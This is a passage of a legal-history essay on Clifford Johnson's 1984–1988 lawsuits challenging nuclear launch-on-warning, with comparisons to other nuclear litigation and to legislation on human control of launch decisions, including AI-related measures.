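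Johnson's strongest reply is that the President's power to refuse means little if he has no grounds for refusing. He would be answering a question framed by others, using evidence that reached him as a summary of a summary and that he could not examine. Schaefer thought the veto "nearly useless" because the President would have no time for a technically informed judgment, let alone a political one. Borning added that officers would have less chance to check the computers' output as the data grew and the time shortened. Computer systems usually give no sign when they meet a situation their designers did not foresee.

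Some of the Pentagon's own analysts had similar worries. In the 1978 study they accepted that a President could decide to retaliate within a few minutes, but wrote that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". To decide that quickly, he and every potential successor would have to know the warning systems thoroughly beforehand. Another Carter-era study objected to forcing a "use or lose" choice on the President when he had other options.

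As Borning described Garwin's 1979 proposal, officials would settle everything in advance, and the President would only have to confirm that a massive attack was under way. About fifty missiles would then launch on satellite evidence alone, without waiting for the radars. In Garwin's preferred version, they would fly unarmed until they received a coded command. He also discussed a variant in which they would launch armed and a command could disarm them. In that variant, the warheads would explode unless someone sent the command, and Johnson's word "autonomous" would have been much more accurate. Nothing in the declassified record suggests that the military adopted the proposal.

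Johnson also overstated how much a President would depend on computers. The President would be talking to officers, and in June 1980 officers noticed that the numbers made no sense and checked them against the sensors. A President who has ten minutes, a warning from two kinds of sensor and a general to explain it is making a decision when he orders a launch, though it may be a terrible one. Law and ordinary speech both treat hurried choices as choices, as when a police officer fires after two seconds' thought. Johnson could fairly say that a few frightened minutes are a very bad way to start a nuclear war, but that is a complaint about the quality of the President's decision and doesn't show that the decision had passed to a computer.

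With only a minute or less to decide, however, Johnson was right that the President could not do it, and the Pentagon's 1981 report supported his view. It does not follow that a computer would decide. Either nobody would launch before the warheads landed, or an officer with advance authority would. The 1978 study had noted that a dependable launch-under-attack option would need some way to transfer authority quickly to "a properly briefed and survivable figure" if the President could not be reached. According to Blair, senior commanders did have predelegated authority, and their instructions required them to wait for confirmation of an attack, though not for evidence of massive destruction. The Strategic Air Command called a launch of that kind "launch under attack."

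Johnson seems to have seen this by the time of his second suit. Borning summarised it as a complaint that the Secretary of Defense was already operating a launch-on-warning capability, which unlawfully delegated the President's powers to subordinates because the President would not have time to decide. That part of the argument now concerned a decision by a general rather than a computer. This was closer to what the records and Blair's account suggest than anything in the 1984 complaint, but proving it would have required the commanders' instructions, which were secret.

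## What the courts ruled in 1984, 1985 and 1988

The judges who ended Johnson's first suit never saw any of these secret records. The district court dismissed the case, and the appeal court upheld the dismissal for a different reason that left Johnson free to sue again. The rulings are easy to confuse in short accounts because both suits have the same name, plaintiff and defendant.

### July 1984: a political question

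The district court dismissed the first suit on 18 July 1984, twenty weeks after Johnson filed it. According to the Los Angeles Times, the judge said that it raised "political issues" that the courts are not competent to decide. Both lawyers described the ruling similarly at the Ninth Circuit hearing, where Penrose defended it as a dismissal under the political-question doctrine and Brisson asked whether the lower court had been wrong to find the complaint not justiciable. Brisson also asked whether Johnson had standing but did not say that the lower court had made a mistake on that point, so the district judge may not have ruled on it.

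A lawsuit can be controversial or partisan without raising a "political question". Justice Brennan wrote in *Baker v. Carr* that the doctrine concerns "political questions", not "political cases", and courts hear plenty of lawsuits with political consequences. One of the appeal judges seems to have suspected Penrose of confusing the two, because he asked Penrose to define politics and to say whether he meant that courts should stay out of political affairs. Judges are "not competent" in the legal sense when they lack the authority to decide a question, or have no legal way of reaching an answer, however well they understand the subject. The newspaper's phrase fits more than one of the six *Baker* tests, so it does not show which of them persuaded the district judge.

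The district judge had to accept as true the facts Johnson alleged, including the open threat to launch on an electronic warning and the lack of time for competent judgment. The judge held, in effect, that even on those facts no federal court could decide whether the Constitution allowed launch on warning, so more evidence about the warning system would have made no difference.

The ruling had little force beyond Johnson's own case, because other judges do not have to follow a single district court's decision. A published Ninth Circuit opinion, however, binds the federal courts of nine western states, including Montana, where the Air Force kept 200 of its Minuteman missiles. If the appeal judges had published an opinion adopting the district court's reasoning, nobody in those states could have brought the same challenge unless the Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court overruled it.

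### November 1985: no dispute to decide

The appeal judges took a little over four months to rule. On 20 November 1985 the Los Angeles Times reported that they had upheld the dismissal on different grounds. They said there was no evidence that the government had officially adopted a launch-on-warning policy, and that federal courts cannot give advisory opinions. Without such a policy in force, a ruling would only have been advice about what the Constitution would require if there were one.

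Appeal courts review a judgment rather than the reasons for it, so they may uphold a dismissal for a reason that the lower court never mentioned. Penrose had not argued this ground at the hearing, although the government's written brief may have raised it. The judges' questions to Brisson had pointed towards it.

The rule against advisory opinions is nearly as old as the federal courts. In 1793, when Britain and France were at war, President Washington wanted to know what American treaties and neutrality required of him. Thomas Jefferson, his Secretary of State, asked the justices of the Supreme Court to help with a list of legal questions, and they declined to answer. Later judges based the rule on the wording of the Constitution, which gives federal courts power over "cases" and "controversies".

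Johnson did not break this rule simply by asking for a declaratory judgment. Congress had authorised such judgments in 1934, and the Supreme Court upheld the statute in 1937 because it applied only to actual controversies. A judge therefore has to look at the dispute to tell a permissible declaration from forbidden advice. Under the Ninth Circuit's 1972 decision in *Mottola v. Nixon*, the plaintiffs need a personal stake and opponents with adverse legal interests, and the dispute has to be immediate enough to justify a declaration.

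On the question of immediacy, the judges in *Mottola* cited *Golden v. Zwicker*, a 1969 Supreme Court decision. New York law prohibited anonymous election leaflets, and Zwicker wanted to hand out some criticising a congressman. He asked for a declaration that the law was unconstitutional. Before the case was over, the congressman left the House to become a judge and was unlikely to run again. The Supreme Court held that the dispute no longer had enough "immediacy and reality". The law was still in force and Zwicker still objected to it, but he had no prospect of breaking it in the way he had described.

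Johnson and Weinberger plainly had opposing interests, and the newspaper reported nothing about Johnson's personal stake. His difficulty was showing immediacy, because the declaration Brisson had asked for concerned orders that might never be given. The Supreme Court had said since 1923 that a plaintiff need not wait for an injury that is "certainly impending", but Johnson's complaint alleged only that the use of launch-on-warning capability was "certainly possible".

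The newspaper's report of "no evidence" is odd, because a plaintiff does not usually have to produce evidence before a court rules on a motion to dismiss. The judges may have looked for evidence anyway, as they can when they doubt their jurisdiction. But it seems more likely that they found Johnson had not clearly alleged that a policy was in force, and that the reporter condensed this into a lack of evidence. That would fit Brisson's remark at the hearing that Johnson might have to amend his complaint. If so, the immediate cause of his defeat was poor drafting rather than military secrecy.

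The words "officially adopted" are harder to reconcile with the complaint, because Johnson had worded his definition to avoid having to prove an official policy. Even with the secret record, the judges would not have had a simple answer, because Reagan's directive, according to the National Security Archive, neither relied on launch on warning nor strictly prohibited it.

The judges still had good reason to want a definite policy before them. Johnson's definition covered both a President who consults his generals before giving the order and a scheme like Garwin's variant with armed missiles, but his argument that a computer had taken command applies only to the second. Without knowing which arrangement the Pentagon had, a judge would have had to rule the same way on both.

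Johnson's best reply would have been that there would never be a better time to decide the case. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), the Supreme Court let drug companies challenge a labelling rule before the government had enforced it against anyone. Judges were to consider whether the issues were fit for a decision and how much hardship a delay would cause the parties. The companies had to change their labels and advertising at great expense or risk prosecution. Johnson did not have to change anything he did, which counted against him, but he could not usefully sue after a launch, so delay would leave him without a remedy. Neither Brisson nor the judges discussed this argument at the hearing.

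Johnson's first suit therefore ended without a decision on whether launch on warning was constitutional. Neither court weighed the false alerts, because the grounds for its ruling did not require it. The appeal judges' remarks about fallible machines came in questions and asides during the argument, so they have no legal force and are not findings of the Ninth Circuit.

### What Johnson could do after each ruling

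Johnson lost in both courts, but the appeal ruling left him in a better position than the district court's had. Under the federal rules, a dismissal for lack of jurisdiction does not decide the merits, so the plaintiff may sue again over the same matter if he fixes the defect. He cannot refile the same complaint, because the decision that it presented no live dispute still binds him. When an appeal court upholds a judgment on a new ground, the lower court's reason generally stops binding the parties. The political-question ruling of 1984 therefore did not prevent Johnson from filing a second suit, and he knew from the 1985 ruling what to change.

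The practical difference between the two grounds shows in what would happen if the facts or the law changed.

| Change after the dismissal | If the court had found a political question | If the court had refused an advisory opinion |
|---|---|---|
| The government admits that the procedures are in force | The suit still fails | The main defect is gone |
| A missile officer sues over his own orders | The suit still fails | He can point to real orders, if secrecy rules let him |
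| Congress bans launch on warning and the President keeps it | A judge may be able to compare the orders with the statute | The plaintiff still has to show that the orders exist |

The Supreme Court had divided over a similar difference in 1979. President Carter had announced that he would end a defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate, and Senator Goldwater, who would investigate the false alerts the following year, sued him. Justice Rehnquist and three colleagues thought the case raised a political question that no court should decide. Justice Powell agreed that the Court should dismiss the case, but only because Congress had not yet confronted the President. If it did, he thought, judges would have a duty to settle the dispute. Johnson's district judge had taken Rehnquist's approach and treated the lawsuit as a political question. The appeal judges were closer to Powell in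 finding that the dispute was not ready for a court, but their reason was the lack of a definite policy rather than the lack of a confrontation with Congress.

A political-question dismissal is not always permanent, because the doctrine applies to a particular question and Congress can sometimes change the question by passing a law. In 2002 it gave Americans born in Jerusalem the right to have Israel recorded as their birthplace on their passports. The State Department refused, and the lower courts dismissed a family's lawsuit as a political question about the status of Jerusalem. In *Zivotofsky v. Clinton*, in 2012, the Supreme Court reversed them because the family was asking whether a statute was constitutional, which judges routinely decide. Johnson had no such statute, so a judge who thought launch on warning was a political question in 1984 would have had no reason to think differently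 about a better-drafted complaint in 1986.

When the missing facts are secret, a dismissal for seeking an advisory opinion also leaves plaintiffs less chance to sue again than it seems to. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and others challenged a law that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. They thought the government was probably listening to their calls. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that they lacked standing because they could not show that interception of their own calls was "certainly impending". The targets were secret, so the plaintiffs probably had no way to show this.

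A few months later Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked an order requiring the telephone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records. This was a different surveillance programme, but the leak shows how one document can help a plaintiff establish standing. The American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, sued, and in 2015 the federal appeals court in New York held that it had standing and that the programme went beyond what Congress had authorised.

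Nobody leaked the nuclear war plan to Johnson. If someone had, the government could still have used the political-question argument again, because the appeal judges had upheld the dismissal without relying on it. That does not necessarily mean they rejected the argument. After Penrose's concession at the hearing, they could rule that the facts were missing without deciding what would happen if the facts were available.

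### June 1988: the second suit

Johnson appealed the second suit to the Ninth Circuit, so the district court had ruled against him, at least in part. Justia's *1988 Ninth Circuit US Court of Appeals Case Law* dates the appeal ruling to 27 June 1988 and gives its citation as 851 F.2d 233 (volume 851 of the *Federal Reporter*, second series, starting on page 233).

The list gives the parties as Clifford J. Johnson and Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger, although Weinberger had resigned in November 1987 and Frank Carlucci was Secretary by the time of the ruling. This made no legal difference, because when an official who is being sued in his official capacity leaves office, his successor automatically takes his place in the case, even if the court keeps the old name on its papers. But the old name makes it easier to confuse this appeal with the one in 1985.

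Judge Beezer, who wrote the 1988 opinion, was not one of the three judges who heard Johnson's lawyer in 1985. His opinion and the publisher's summary together take up little more than three pages, judging by the next decision Justia lists from the volume, which starts on page 236. That is too short for a detailed review of the warning system's record.

Beezer's opinion opens by saying that the appellant "alleges" the "implementation" of launch on warning. Judges normally begin an opinion by describing the plaintiff's claims without accepting them, so the court was not acknowledging that the United States had such a policy.

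Johnson's allegation that the government had implemented launch on warning removed only one obstacle to his suit. The danger he described still threatened him no more than anyone else in California, and the government could again argue that launch on warning was a political question. His allegation also had to be specific enough to persuade a judge that the dispute was real.

Any of these obstacles could have defeated the second suit, and only Beezer's 1988 opinion can establish what decided it. The 1985 ruling is weak evidence because different judges were considering a different complaint. The 1984 ruling is also weak evidence, because it came from a district court and the appeal judges upheld the result for another reason. The newspaper's account of November 1985 describes a different case. Citing 851 F.2d 233 for the advisory-opinion or political-question ground is therefore accurate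 only if that ground appears in the 1988 opinion itself.

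## How other nuclear lawsuits fared, and what legislation has done

In March 1988, three months before Beezer's opinion, three other judges of the Ninth Circuit ruled on a lawsuit about nuclear war. The government again argued that the case raised a political question, but these judges rejected the argument. The plaintiffs objected to radio towers and relied on an environmental statute instead of the Constitution. Whether a court would rule on a nuclear lawsuit depended largely on which law the plaintiffs accused the government of breaking.

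### Suits that called a weapon too dangerous

The suit most like Johnson's challenged the cruise missiles at Greenham Common. The women who lived nearby argued that the missiles made a nuclear war or accident likely. They said the United States had long been willing to use nuclear weapons first if an enemy attacked a NATO country, and the missiles would make first use easier. They also said the Soviet Union might strike the base to destroy the missiles before anyone could fire them, and that a missile might explode on the ground. The two members of Congress who joined the suit added that the deployment violated Congress's power to declare war.

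Judge Edelstein rejected part of the government's defence. Its lawyers argued, under the first of the *Baker* tests, that the Constitution gives foreign policy to the President. Edelstein replied that the plaintiffs were asking whether the deployment was legal, not whether it was wise, and that the Constitution gives legal questions to the courts.

Edelstein dismissed the case on the second test, the lack of a workable standard. He wrote in a footnote that to uphold the claim about Congress, he would have had to find that the deployment was "tantamount to a declaration of war" or made one inevitable. One of Johnson's appeal judges put a similar theory to Penrose a year later, that setting up a launch-on-warning capability amounts to declaring war without Congress. Edelstein thought no court could test such a claim, because the evidence was held by the White House, the Pentagon, the CIA and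 several foreign governments, and much of it was secret. A court would also have had to predict the effect of the missiles, which the government expected to deter a war and bring the Soviet Union to negotiate.

A judge would have had to study the warning system to assess Johnson's prediction of a "substantial probability" of accidental war, even if Johnson had replied that he was complaining about American procedures and did not need to predict what the Soviet Union would do.

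The Second Circuit upheld the dismissal in a short opinion, mostly on a ground Edelstein had rejected, that the Constitution clearly committed the women's complaint to the elected branches. The judges found the congressmen's claim premature, citing Justice Powell's opinion in Goldwater's suit over the Taiwan treaty. Their reasoning left much less room to challenge a deployment than Edelstein's, under which a plaintiff with a usable legal standard might still have sued.

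Courts had refused such cases before. Edelstein quoted a 1963 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington against more than two hundred plaintiffs, including eight Nobel laureates, who had sued to stop nuclear tests. In that decision Warren Burger, later Chief Justice, wrote that judges were "neither gods nor godlike" and that voters could remove their elected representatives but not their judges.

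### Suits over a step the government had skipped

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to prepare an environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. An agency that has properly considered the harm may still take the action.

The radio towers were part of the Ground Wave Emergency Network (GWEN), which the Air Force was building to carry messages to American nuclear forces during and after a nuclear war. According to Brunetti's (1988) summary of the evidence in *No Gwen Alliance of Lane County v. Aldridge*, the opponents' witnesses said that the 300-foot towers would make nuclear war more likely and harder to control, and would make the surrounding areas priority targets. The Alliance wanted the Air Force to discuss these risks in its environmental documents. The district judge refused to require it,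 saying that he could not "conceptually divorce" the contents of a document from the political question of whether GWEN made war more likely.

Brunetti and his two colleagues agreed that courts have no standard for reviewing the decision to build GWEN. But they said a judge can check whether an agency has discussed the effects that a statute requires it to discuss, and they held that the environmental act has no exception for national defence.

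The Alliance then lost on the merits. It admitted that its prediction was speculative, but argued that the Air Force should print it beside the Air Force's own speculation that the towers would deter war. The judges applied an earlier ruling about a dam, under which an agency need not discuss remote and highly speculative consequences. They wrote that everyone already knew a nuclear war would be catastrophic and that describing one would "serve no useful purpose".

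So the statute got the Alliance past the political-question doctrine, but its claim still failed because the risk of war was uncertain. Johnson might have done somewhat better on this point because he had the Senate's count of false alerts, while the Alliance had only expert opinion.

The other environmental suit, *Romer v. Carlucci*, concerned the MX missiles that the Scowcroft commission had recommended putting in existing silos. In 1983 Congress agreed to buy the first 21 and, in the same act, ordered the Air Force to prepare a full environmental statement on their "proposed deployment and peacetime operations". Colorado's governor, several local governments and five campaigning groups sued because they thought the statement was inadequate. Colorado's complaints included its water supply and a geological fault. The groups said the Air Force had not properly discussed accidents, including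 an accidental launch, the use of the missiles in war, or other weapons and ways of basing the missiles. A federal judge in Nebraska dismissed the whole suit as a political question.

The Eighth Circuit reheard the case with its full bench and reversed him in 1988. Heaney, writing for the majority, called it "disingenuous" of the Air Force to argue that nobody could enforce a duty that Congress had imposed in return for paying for the missiles. He relied on a 1986 Supreme Court case in which conservation groups wanted the Secretary of Commerce to declare that Japan was exceeding international whaling quotas. The declaration would have triggered American sanctions and undone an agreement with Japan. The Supreme Court ruled for the Secretary, but it held that judges could decide what the sanctions statute required of him, even if their decision caused diplomatic difficulties.

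Heaney used the wording of the 1983 act to decide which complaints the lower court should hear. Colorado's complaints could all go ahead because they concerned deployment or peacetime operation. The groups' complaint about accidents could also go ahead, but their complaints about wartime use, other weapons and other ways of basing the missiles could not. The dissenters would have allowed the argument about basing, but even they thought it unreasonable to expect an environmental statement to cover the intentional use of nuclear weapons.

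Heaney did not say whether a launch on a false alert would be an accident in the missiles' peacetime operation or an intentional use. The President would have ordered it intentionally, but in peacetime and because of a technical failure. The Air Force arguably had to discuss the danger that Johnson had described if a court treated such a launch as an accident, but no court could require that discussion if the launch was an intentional use.

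Even a complete victory might not have removed any missiles. Heaney held that the district judge could declare the statement inadequate, and left the question of an injunction for later.

### What the statute supplied

The environmental plaintiffs had a large practical advantage over Johnson. In *Romer* a judge could compare an act of Congress with a document the Air Force had published, without estimating the chance of war or seeing a secret plan. Because Congress had ordered the document, a judge who enforced the order would be carrying out the wishes of one elected branch, whereas Johnson was asking a judge to overrule the President when Congress had said nothing.

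In *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company v. United States*, the case about the Sudanese factory, Griffith (2010) stated the general principle that whether a case raises a political question depends on what the plaintiff asks the court to decide about the military action. Judges may decide whether the executive exceeded or violated a statute, but not whether a military decision was wise.

Recent cases show that plaintiffs can still use this route. *Savannah River Site Watch v. United States Department of Energy* (2024) concerned plans to make plutonium cores for nuclear warheads at two sites. A federal judge in South Carolina ruled for the plaintiffs on one claim, under the environmental act, and dismissed the other four for lack of standing. In August 2026 a federal judge in Oregon ordered the Pentagon to resume its frozen reviews of proposed wind farms. The order is temporary until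 the court decides the case, according to the law firm Snell & Wilmer's *Nationwide Preliminary Injunction Ordering Department of Defense to Resume Review* (2026). In the opinion, *Renewable NW v. Hegseth* (2026), the judge noted that Congress had defined an "unacceptable risk to the national security" for these reviews and wrote that the Pentagon's review "is not a black box". Reviewing wind farms is very different from ordering a launch, but the Pentagon was relying on national security and still had to follow Congress's definition.

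Environmental lawsuits have become harder to win, however, because in 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies over what an environmental impact statement should cover. A suit like the one over GWEN would probably fail more quickly today.

Some questions also remain unfit for courts to decide even when Congress passes a statute about them. Griffith gave the example of the law under which the Secretary of State lists foreign terrorist organisations. Judges may check whether a group is foreign and has engaged in terrorism, but not whether its terrorism threatens national security, although the statute requires that too. By the same reasoning, if a law let citizens sue whenever launch procedures were "too dangerous", courts would still not rule on whether they were. Kavanaugh, who was then an appeal judge and joined the Supreme Court in 2018, disagreed in the same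 case, arguing that the political-question doctrine does not apply to claims that the government broke a statute.

### A treaty instead of a statute

Treaties have been much less useful to plaintiffs than statutes. The United States exploded 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, and in 2014 the islands' government sued in the federal district court where Johnson had filed his second suit. The government relied on Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which each party "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. It asked the judge to declare the United States in breach and to order the country to take all steps needed to comply within a year, including calling for negotiations.

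The Ninth Circuit upheld the suit's dismissal. McKeown (2017), in *Republic of the Marshall Islands v. United States*, found that Article VI was not "self-executing", meaning that American courts cannot enforce it directly. A promise to "undertake" future negotiations is addressed to politicians, and no judge can say which disarmament measures are "effective". Because courts could not enforce the article, they could not remedy the islands' injury, so the islands also lacked standing. The case also raised a political question, because the Constitution leaves it to the President to decide whether and how to negotiate, and the suit would have had the courts supervise those decisions.

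The Marshall Islands had also sued in the International Court of Justice. In 2016 the court dismissed the country's cases against Britain, India and Pakistan, finding that no legal dispute had existed when it filed them. Johnson's first suit had ended in a similar way.

Two points in McKeown's opinion would have hurt Johnson. In a footnote she quoted Judge Robert Bork's view that none of the general principles in the first two articles of the United Nations Charter was meant for courts to enforce. Johnson's second count rested on Article 2(3). The islands also argued that the district judge should have considered their request for a declaration separately, but McKeown answered that the law on declaratory judgments creates no new rights, so a plaintiff must already have a right that a court can enforce. By that reasoning, Brisson's plan to ask only for a declaration would not have helped Johnson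 unless he could first show such a right.

### Standing and secrecy

The GWEN ruling was more favorable than might be expected to plaintiffs who fear the same disaster as everyone else. Some of the Alliance's members hiked, fished and watched birds where the Air Force planned to build towers, and many lived in areas that would suffer if it ever used the system. The Air Force objected that many other people would suffer the same injury. Brunetti answered that the Supreme Court had rejected that argument in 1973, in a case brought by students who used the parks around Washington. So Johnson's case did not have to fail just because a nuclear war would threaten everyone.

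The Supreme Court has since become stricter about standing, and has described the 1973 case as its outer limit. In 2021 it held that Congress can create a legal right but cannot give standing to people who were not concretely harmed by a violation of it. Under present law, people who live beside a missile silo would have a better chance than Johnson, who lived in California and feared a war. But their strongest claims would be about construction, traffic and accidents on site, because launch procedures do not affect neighbours until someone uses them.

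Secrecy is a harder problem, and a statute does not remove it. In *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), environmental groups wanted the Navy to publish an environmental statement about storing nuclear weapons at a base in Hawaii. Brunetti cited the case to show that the environmental act applies to the military, and that the Navy had to consider the effects even if it could not publish them. But the plaintiffs lost. The Navy would neither confirm nor deny that it planned to store nuclear weapons there, so nobody could establish that it had a duty to prepare a statement. The Supreme Court concluded that no judge could examine whether the Navy had obeyed the law. The GWEN and MX plaintiffs avoided this problem because the Air Force had announced its plans, but it has never announced the orders for launching on warning.

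### Whether judges should settle disputes between the branches

Many lawyers think that courts have a duty to decide which branch holds a power, even a military one. Griffith's opinion gives them some support. He wrote that courts will rightly hear most claims that the government has violated the Constitution, including claims that touch on foreign relations. His example was a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court struck down the veto that Congress had used over executive decisions, even though Congress also used it in matters of war. Edelstein had viewed the first *Baker* test in much the same way.

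The Ninth Circuit applied a version of this view in June 2025, when California challenged President Trump's decision to take command of its National Guard. The government cited *Martin v. Mott*, a case about the militia in the War of 1812, and argued that no court could review the decision. The judges rejected that argument because a statute set conditions for taking command, but they said they had to defer heavily to the President's assessment of the facts.

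On this view, Johnson's Article I objection was suitable for a court to decide because it concerned legal authority rather than strategy. But the judge would have had to know what the President had set up, so secrecy may have been a bigger obstacle to this part of Johnson's case than the political-question doctrine.

### What Congress has put on paper

Johnson had no law to rely on that limited how the United States may launch nuclear weapons, though Congress has considered several. In a Congressional Research Service memorandum, *Legislation Limiting the President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons*, Mulligan (2017) traced the idea of such limits to an amendment that Senator William Fulbright proposed in 1972.

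Almost all the attention has gone to first use, or starting a nuclear exchange. But Johnson worried about a President who believes the other side has already started one. The table shows how four measures would treat that situation and a launch that no human approves.

| Measure | Main rule | A launch with no human approval | A President believes a false alert and launches | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
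| Fulbright amendment, 1972 | No nuclear use without Congress, except in response to a nuclear attack or an "irrevocable launch" | Illegal unless an enemy really has launched | Illegal, but nobody would know in time | Senate rejected it, 68 to 10 |
| Restricting First-Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, 2017 text | No first use unless Congress declares war and expressly authorises it | Illegal | Legal | Did not become law |
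| Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, 2023 | No federal money for autonomous weapons to launch nuclear weapons, or to choose targets for them, without meaningful human control | Illegal to pay for | Legal | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025 | A statement of policy on artificial intelligence and nuclear safeguards | Contrary to the policy if artificial intelligence is involved | Consistent with the policy | Law since December 2024 |

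The 2017 bill depended on the President's own judgment, because it defined a first-use strike as one "conducted without the President determining that the enemy has first launched a nuclear strike". A President who looked at the screens of November 1979 and concluded that 1,400 missiles were coming would have made that determination, so under the bill he could have launched without asking Congress. Fulbright's exception depended on whether the enemy had actually launched, which is stricter as written. But *Martin v. Mott* suggests that courts would leave that judgment to the President.

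Later versions of the first-use bill appear to have changed the test, requiring the Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to confirm to the President that there has been a nuclear strike. This would come close to banning launch on warning if "strike" means an explosion. If the word also covers missiles in flight, the bill would involve two more people in the decision without allowing more time for it. No version had become law by the end of 2025, and any still before the present Congress will lapse in January 2027.

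The 2023 bill introduced by Senator Edward Markey and several House members came closest to addressing the version of Johnson's complaint in which a machine decides to launch. It would not have changed the arrangement described in the declassified records, in which officers assess a warning and a President gives the order.

The measure that did become law is weaker. Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025 makes it American policy that the use of artificial intelligence "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". This wording protects the steps that follow the President's decision, but does not mention how he reaches it or how good the warning has to be. Because the policy applies only to artificial intelligence, it would not have covered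 the faulty chip of June 1980 or the software that failed to check the chip's output.

Three years earlier, in the act for fiscal year 2022, Congress had ordered an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons and their warning and command systems. The executive branch promised in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the President's decisions. This promise goes further than Section 1638 because it also covers the information the President receives, but a later administration can withdraw it without asking Congress.

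### Who could enforce these measures

Section 1638 is almost certainly unenforceable in court, because it states what "should not" happen without ordering anyone to do anything. It resembles the treaty language that the Marshall Islands sued unsuccessfully to enforce. In *Romer*, by contrast, the Air Force was under an order to write a particular document, and Heaney refused to treat that order as mere advice.

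A ban on spending, like the one in the 2023 bill, would have more force. Officials who knowingly violate such a ban can face prosecution, and government auditors can report them. The House of Representatives might also sue. In 2020 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the House could sue over President Trump's spending on a border wall, although the Supreme Court set that ruling aside the next year after the dispute had ended. Individual members are in a weaker position. Mulligan cited a 2000 case in which the same appeals court held that members of Congress lacked standing to challenge the bombing of Yugoslavia.

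Even a missile officer, who would receive the orders, would probably have to refuse one first and raise its illegality when the Air Force punished him. When an army captain asked a court whether the campaign against the Islamic State was legal, the district judge held that he lacked standing and that the case raised a political question. A fully automated launch system would have no launch crew, so no officer could challenge it by refusing an order.

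If a plaintiff got past standing, the President's lawyers could argue that the law itself was unconstitutional. According to Mulligan, opponents of limits on first use say that Congress cannot forbid the President to use a weapon already in the arsenal, just as it cannot order a unit from one hill to another. Senator Jacob Javits was more cautious in the 1972 debate, saying that Congress could refuse to build a weapon but that he doubted it could tell the President how to use one it had already supplied. The Justice Department went much further in a 2001 memorandum on terrorism, which stated that the method and timing of a military response were "for the President alone" to decide.

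Supporters of a limit reply that if Congress may refuse to create nuclear forces, it may also attach conditions to their use. They can cite Justice Jackson's opinion in the steel seizure case, in which he wrote that the President's power is at its lowest when he acts against the will of Congress. Mulligan found no case in which a court had struck down an act of Congress for interfering with the President's conduct of military operations. In 2015 the Supreme Court let a President defy a statute on foreign relations in the dispute over Jerusalem and passports, but that case concerned his power to recognise foreign governments.

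The President's lawyers would have their strongest case against a law restricting his response to an actual attack, where courts have recognised his power to act alone. They would have a harder time attacking a law that required a human being to order every launch. Such a law would leave the decision with the Commander in Chief and stop anyone from giving it to a machine, which is what Johnson's Article II objection demanded. The President's lawyers might answer that he exercises his command when he sets up an automatic response in advance, just as he does when he gives general advance authority to fire. A judge would then have to decide whether setting up an automatic response is an exercise of command or a way of giving it away, and the plaintiff would have a statute to rely on.

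But an outsider is unlikely to find out that the Pentagon has broken a law about secret launch procedures. The members of Congress who oversee the Pentagon's secret programmes might, and they have better tools than a lawsuit. Mulligan noted that many scholars expect Congress and the executive branch to settle such disputes by negotiation, if they settle them at all. Heaney's opinion describes one such negotiation, over the MX missile. Late in 1982 Congress rejected President Reagan's plan to pack the missiles closely together in very strong silos. It withheld the money until he had reported in detail on the alternatives and both houses had approved his choice. He appointed the Scowcroft commission, adopted its recommendation and got his first missiles. To change the policy on launch on warning, Congress could likewise withhold money for the missiles or the warning satellites until the President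 changed the launch procedures.
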